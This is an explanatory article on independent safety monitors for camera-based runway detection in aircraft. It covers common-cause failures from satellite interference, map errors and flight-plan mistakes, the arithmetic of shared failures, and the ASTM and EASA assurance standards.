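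The files used to generate the images also record the aircraft's exact position and the runway it was meant to approach. Researchers could add realistic satellite-positioning and heading errors, project the target runway's corners, and count how often the check accepted the target and rejected its neighbour at each distance.

Such a test should also include errors in the map. Bougacha and colleagues found that the coordinates in the open database of runway corners they used were usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had repainted its markings. At one mile, an error of 5 metres is only about 0.15 degrees, too small to confuse a runway with a taxiway 400 feet away. At 300 metres it is nearly 1 degree, so a threshold suitable for one mile might cause false rejections just before landing.

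Synthetic images can't show how a detector behaves on real approaches. Airbus's dataset of a million images has most of what a realistic test would need, including scenes with several runways, surveyed coordinates for the runway corners, and accurate reference positions from differential GPS. The dataset is proprietary, so Airbus would have to run the test itself or share the data.

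## What makes a monitor independent of the system it checks

A monitor can catch an error only if the fault that caused it hasn't also given the monitor wrong data. Two systems can seem separate and still depend on one satellite receiver or one flight-plan entry. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault makes both fail.

A runway monitor and the pilot or system it checks can share five things:

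- **Sensor:** whatever measures the aircraft's position or sees the runway.
- **Map:** the stored locations of the runways.
- **Software:** the code, and the computer that runs it.
- **Training data:** the images a network learned from, or the experience behind a pilot's expectations.
- **Intended runway:** the source of the belief about which runway the aircraft should use.

The fewer of these they share, the more independent the monitor is. The table compares three of the checks described so far.

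| | RAAS checking a pilot | ARV checking a crew | Map check on a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Separate on a visual approach (GPS and the pilot's eyes) | Separate on a visual approach (radar and the crew's eyes) | Separate, unless the camera system also uses satellite position |
| Map | Separate (database and the pilot's charts or memory) | Separate (FAA runway zones and the crew's charts or memory) | Usually shared, because both need the runway's stored corners |
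| Software | Separate | Separate | Shared if both use the same computer or camera-geometry code |
| Training data | Separate | Separate | Mostly separate, but engineers may set the check's limits using the detector's images |
| Intended runway | Shared, because the pilot makes the comparison | Separate (a stored assignment) | Shared if both use the flight plan |

How much a shared item matters depends on the error. The United crew at Pittsburgh knew they were cleared for 28C but mistook 28L for it. RAAS could have helped them because they had the right runway in mind. But a pilot who misheard the clearance as 28L would take the callout "Approaching two eight left" as confirmation.

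Of the three, only ARV gets the intended runway from outside the aircraft, and it does so only at airports that have its wrong-runway alert.

### What a map check adds

Taxiway C at San Francisco looked enough like a runway at night to mislead two pilots. A network trained on runway images could make the same mistake, and a second network trained on the same images might well repeat it. The map check compares positions, so it can distinguish a runway from a taxiway 400 feet away, however similar they look in the dark.

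Few vision systems can have a check like this. Dario and colleagues explain that a conventional safety monitor can use a redundant source to observe what the system it checks observes, but that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A car's software can't look up where pedestrians will be. Runways are easier to check because surveyors have recorded their positions, which rarely change.

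Some monitors, such as the unfamiliar-image and model-behaviour monitors, learn from the network's own training data and can inherit gaps in it. If every training image comes from an airport with one runway, neither the detector nor the monitor was trained on an example of choosing between two.

### Three ways to fail together

Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to land on 28C at Pittsburgh, and the autopilot follows satellite guidance towards it. A satellite error makes the aircraft appear 1,200 feet to the right of its true position. The autopilot steers until the measured position is on 28C's centreline, which lines the aircraft up with 28L. The network outlines the runway straight ahead, which is 28L. The map check uses the same false position, so it predicts that the corners of 28C will be straight ahead. The predicted corners match the detected ones, and the check accepts the wrong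 runway.

A satellite error would hide this mistake only if it were in the right direction and about the right size. If the check tolerates a disagreement of 2 degrees, or about 210 feet at one mile, the error would have to be between roughly 990 and 1,410 feet. For a taxiway 400 feet from the runway, the range is about 190 to 610 feet. Large errors outside these ranges would usually make the check reject the detection.

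Suppose an airport builds a new runway, gives it the old runway's name and turns the old one into a taxiway. With an outdated database, the map check still predicts the corners of the old strip, so the corners match if the network outlines that strip.

Buying the detector's map and the monitor's map from different suppliers may not help, because both suppliers could rely on the same published coordinates. Durand and colleagues propose training the network on every runway where the aircraft will operate, which for Xwing's cargo airline included 65 airports. This should improve detection there, but it can add to the problem because the training images and the database could both be out of date after a runway moves.

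If the crew enter the wrong runway in the flight plan, the camera software and the map check both check the approach against that runway. Asking the crew to enter the runway again after the landing clearance would catch a typing mistake, but not a misheard clearance. A runway assignment sent directly from the controller's system would be more independent.

### What satellite interference does to warnings

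False or missing satellite position has the best-documented effects of these shared faults. Jamming blocks satellite signals, while spoofing sends receivers false ones. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes false "PULL UP" warnings from terrain-warning systems in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control.

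These terrain warnings also take priority over traffic alerts and RAAS callouts, so a false one could hold back a real traffic alert, or delay or block the RAAS callout that names the runway.

Pilots' and manufacturers' documents describe other effects:

- IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) lists false alerts from systems that warn of running off the end of a runway. It also warns that interference can corrupt the ILS receiver.
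- Boeing (2026) lists erroneous position, false EGPWS alerts, loss of ADS-B and loss of the autopilot's approach capability.
- RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces the FAA's list of possible effects on pilots, including mistrust of cockpit systems and "delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts".

No published case appears to show interference making RAAS name the wrong runway or miss a wrong-surface approach. But EASA's bulletin says a misleading position can persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area, including during the approach. Aircraft could therefore arrive with a false position even at an airport far from any interference. RAAS turns itself off when satellite accuracy falls too low, but a receiver that has accepted false signals may still report good accuracy.

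IFALPA also reports effects on systems that nobody had recognized as dependent on satellites. This makes independence harder to judge, because a diagram of the aircraft's systems may show two separate sources when both rely on satellite data upstream. Ground systems can have the same weakness. Multilateration doesn't use the satellite position an aircraft broadcasts, but some of its receivers take their time from GPS.

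EASA asks manufacturers to assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once. It also advises airlines flying into areas with interference to make sure the backup for a broken system doesn't rely on satellites, except on a single flight to a place where engineers can make the repair.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a detector outlines the wrong surface once in 1,000 approaches, and its monitor misses one in 100 of these failures. If the two fail independently, both fail on the same approach with a probability of

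1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's failures come from a cause that also disables the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and one in 100 of the rest. Let *d* be the detector's failure rate, *m* the monitor's ordinary miss rate and *β* the share of detector failures that also disable the monitor:

*P*(both fail) = *d* [*β* + (1 − *β*)*m*]

= 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

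That is about one in 9,200 approaches, or 11 times the rate for independent failures. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *β*.

| Detector failures that also disable the monitor | Both fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 approaches | Same |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 9,200 | 11 times |
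| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 50 times |

When a tenth of failures are shared, cutting the monitor's ordinary miss rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces joint failures by only about 7%, while halving the shared failures reduces them by about 45%. In this example, giving the monitor a separate source for the intended runway could prevent many more joint failures than having it measure the corners more accurately.

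The limits in an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues show how independent a monitor may need to be. They allow the detector to miss a runway once in 10,000 approaches, but allow an erroneous latitude only once in 10 million. Missing the runway leaves the aircraft without camera guidance, while outlining the wrong runway can produce a false position. If the detector outlined the wrong runway once in 10,000 approaches and had to meet the stricter limit, its monitor could miss no more than one in 1,000 of those errors, for any reason. If a tenth of the errors had a cause that also made the monitor fail, it would miss at least 100 times too many.

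Testing might not reveal the problem quickly. A monitor that misses 10.9% of failures has about a 5% chance of catching 26 in a row. If the detector fails once per 1,000 approaches, observing 26 failures would take about 26,000 approaches.

A simulator can produce failures much faster, but it has to include the causes of failure that the system and its monitor share. If engineers add fog and noise to the images but always give the monitor the correct satellite position, database and runway, the monitor may seem to miss only one failure in 100. They also need to test false positions, old maps and wrong flight-plan entries, and to estimate how often each occurs in service.

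### When the monitored party is software

Honeywell leaves much to the crew's judgement. If a runway name isn't the one they expect, they should verify their position and contact air traffic control if necessary. After "Caution Taxiway", they should confirm their position and go around "if appropriate". The crew can look outside, check the ILS and remember whether the airport has authorized landings on the taxiway that day.

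An automated landing system needs instructions for all of this in advance. NASA has outlined a progression for safety functions, from alerting a human, to automation with a human fallback, to full autonomy. At the first level, the function monitors and assesses a hazard but does nothing to mitigate it, which is roughly what RAAS does. Designers who want to remove the pilot's judgement must settle at least three matters.

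The software could ignore the rejected detection, switch to another source of guidance or go around. The right choice depends on the aircraft's height. At 1,000 feet, the software may have time to compare several more images, but at 200 feet, with no other reliable guidance, it should normally go around.

Software can do this faster than a crew. Suppose the system starts a go-around after 15 rejected images in a row, which takes half a second at 30 images a second. An airliner at 250 feet descends about 6 feet in that time. If it then sinks another 26 feet, as at San Francisco, it gets no lower than about 218 feet. With the eight-second crew response assumed earlier, the lowest point was 125 feet.

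The software also goes around at every alarm, no matter how many earlier alarms were false. If the monitor rejected one correct approach in 1,000, a fleet of 100 aircraft making four landings a day each would make a needless go-around every two or three days. The operator might then loosen the monitor's limits or turn it off.

A safe fallback must not depend on the source that has just failed. If the camera and the satellite position disagree, satellite guidance is a poor fallback until the system has established which is wrong. A go-around doesn't require the software to identify the runway, but it still needs a safe path. If the aircraft is lined up with a parallel runway, the procedure for the intended runway may not provide one.

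The basic RAAS advisories can stop working in flight without any message to the crew, but an automated system has to distinguish between a monitor that ran and found no problem and one that could not run.

Suppose jamming makes the monitor unavailable on 20% of approaches in some region, and the system accepts every detection on those approaches. At the earlier failure rates, and with no other shared causes of failure, both protections would fail together about once in 4,800 approaches, or 21 times as often as when the monitor always runs. Rejecting every detection would avoid this, but the aircraft would then lose both camera and satellite guidance at the same time. A better rule might require confirmation from another source, such as the ILS, or return control to the pilot while there is still time to act.

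### Run-time assurance standards

ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes a general design for run-time assurance systems. These systems limit what a complex function can do during flight, because engineers may be unable to verify it fully beforehand. ASTM published the standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general.

A landing system built this way would have four main parts:

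1. The complex function is the neural network and any guidance that relies on it.
2. A safety monitor checks whether the system is staying within set limits. The map check could be part of this monitor.
3. A recovery function provides a simpler, trusted response, such as a go-around.
4. A switch hands control to the recovery function when the monitor detects a violation.

The design also includes a component that manages the input data for the monitor and the other parts. Engineers have to show that the monitor, switch and recovery function are reliable enough for the hazard, while the complex function may need less assurance of its own. This makes shared inputs especially important, because if a false satellite position reaches both the network's guidance and the monitor, even a correctly written switch will leave the network in control.

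### What EASA asks for

EASA's guidance is broader, covering the whole life of a machine-learning system. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) divides AI into levels by the human's role. A camera system that helps a pilot judge alignment would probably be Level 1 (assistance). One that flew the landing under a pilot's supervision would be Level 2, and a pilotless cargo aircraft could be Level 3.

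EASA published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue, open for comment for ten weeks, that would extend the guidance to Level 3. Separately, in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

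For a runway detector and its monitor, the September paper implies several requirements:

- The developer should define where and when the system may operate, and provide evidence that it works safely within those limits. The evidence should cover normal conditions, abnormal conditions and rare cases.
- The developer should explain how alerts, override and recovery work. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. If a system hands control to a pilot at 150 feet, about 12 seconds before landing, the developer would need to show that this is realistic.
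- After the system enters service, someone has to watch for declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour.

According to the paper, an aviation organization that fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output may not need to qualify the tool. If it relies on the output without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A detector that guides an aircraft is not a tool in this sense, but the reasoning is similar, and it depends on the verification being independent. The paper sets no numerical limit on how many failures a system and its check may share.

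Industry committees are writing a more detailed standard, which SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes as guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. Publication was planned for June 2026, but it is unclear whether the committees met that date.

### Does the camera still add anything?

If the map and satellite position are good enough to reject the camera's position estimate, it may seem simpler to land using them without the camera. Either method would give the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and the map is needed with or without the camera.

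Telling two runways apart takes much less accuracy than landing on one of them. A sideways error of 50 feet hardly matters when the runways are 1,200 feet apart, but landing 50 feet off the centreline of a 150-foot-wide runway would put the main wheels on one side of an Airbus A320 only about 12 feet from the edge. In the simulation by Bruvik and colleagues, the camera's sideways error limit was about 8 feet at 2 kilometres, if it had found the right runway. A fairly coarse satellite position can therefore be used to check which runway the camera has found, and the camera can then provide the precision needed for landing.

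The sources also fail in different conditions.

| What fails | What the other sources can do |
|---|---|
| The camera can't see the runway in fog | Satellite position or the ILS can guide the aircraft |
| The network outlines a parallel runway | Satellite position and the map can reject it |
| Jamming blocks the satellite signals | The camera can guide the aircraft, using the map |
| Spoofing produces a false position | The camera can reveal a disagreement |
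| The map has a runway in the wrong place | The camera can reveal a disagreement, if it finds the real runway |

When the camera and satellite position disagree, the system can detect an error but can't determine which source is wrong. It needs a third source, such as the ILS, which may not be independent either. If the flight computer tunes the ILS from the same wrong runway entry, the ILS, the camera and the map check can all match the wrong runway.

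Jamming is harder to handle because it removes the map check when the aircraft most needs the camera. Inertial sensors can briefly carry the last good position forward. If they drift by roughly one nautical mile an hour, the position could be off by about 400 feet after four minutes. That would still be accurate enough to distinguish runways 1,200 feet apart, but not a runway from a taxiway 400 feet away. Spoofing can be worse. IFALPA warns that false satellite data can override more robust sensors, so the inertial position may already be wrong when the crew notice the problem.

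The camera therefore adds least when an aircraft has reliable satellite positioning and a working ILS, which is also when the map check works best. It is most useful at an airport without an ILS during satellite interference, but the system then has to rely on the camera's choice of runway with little to check it against.
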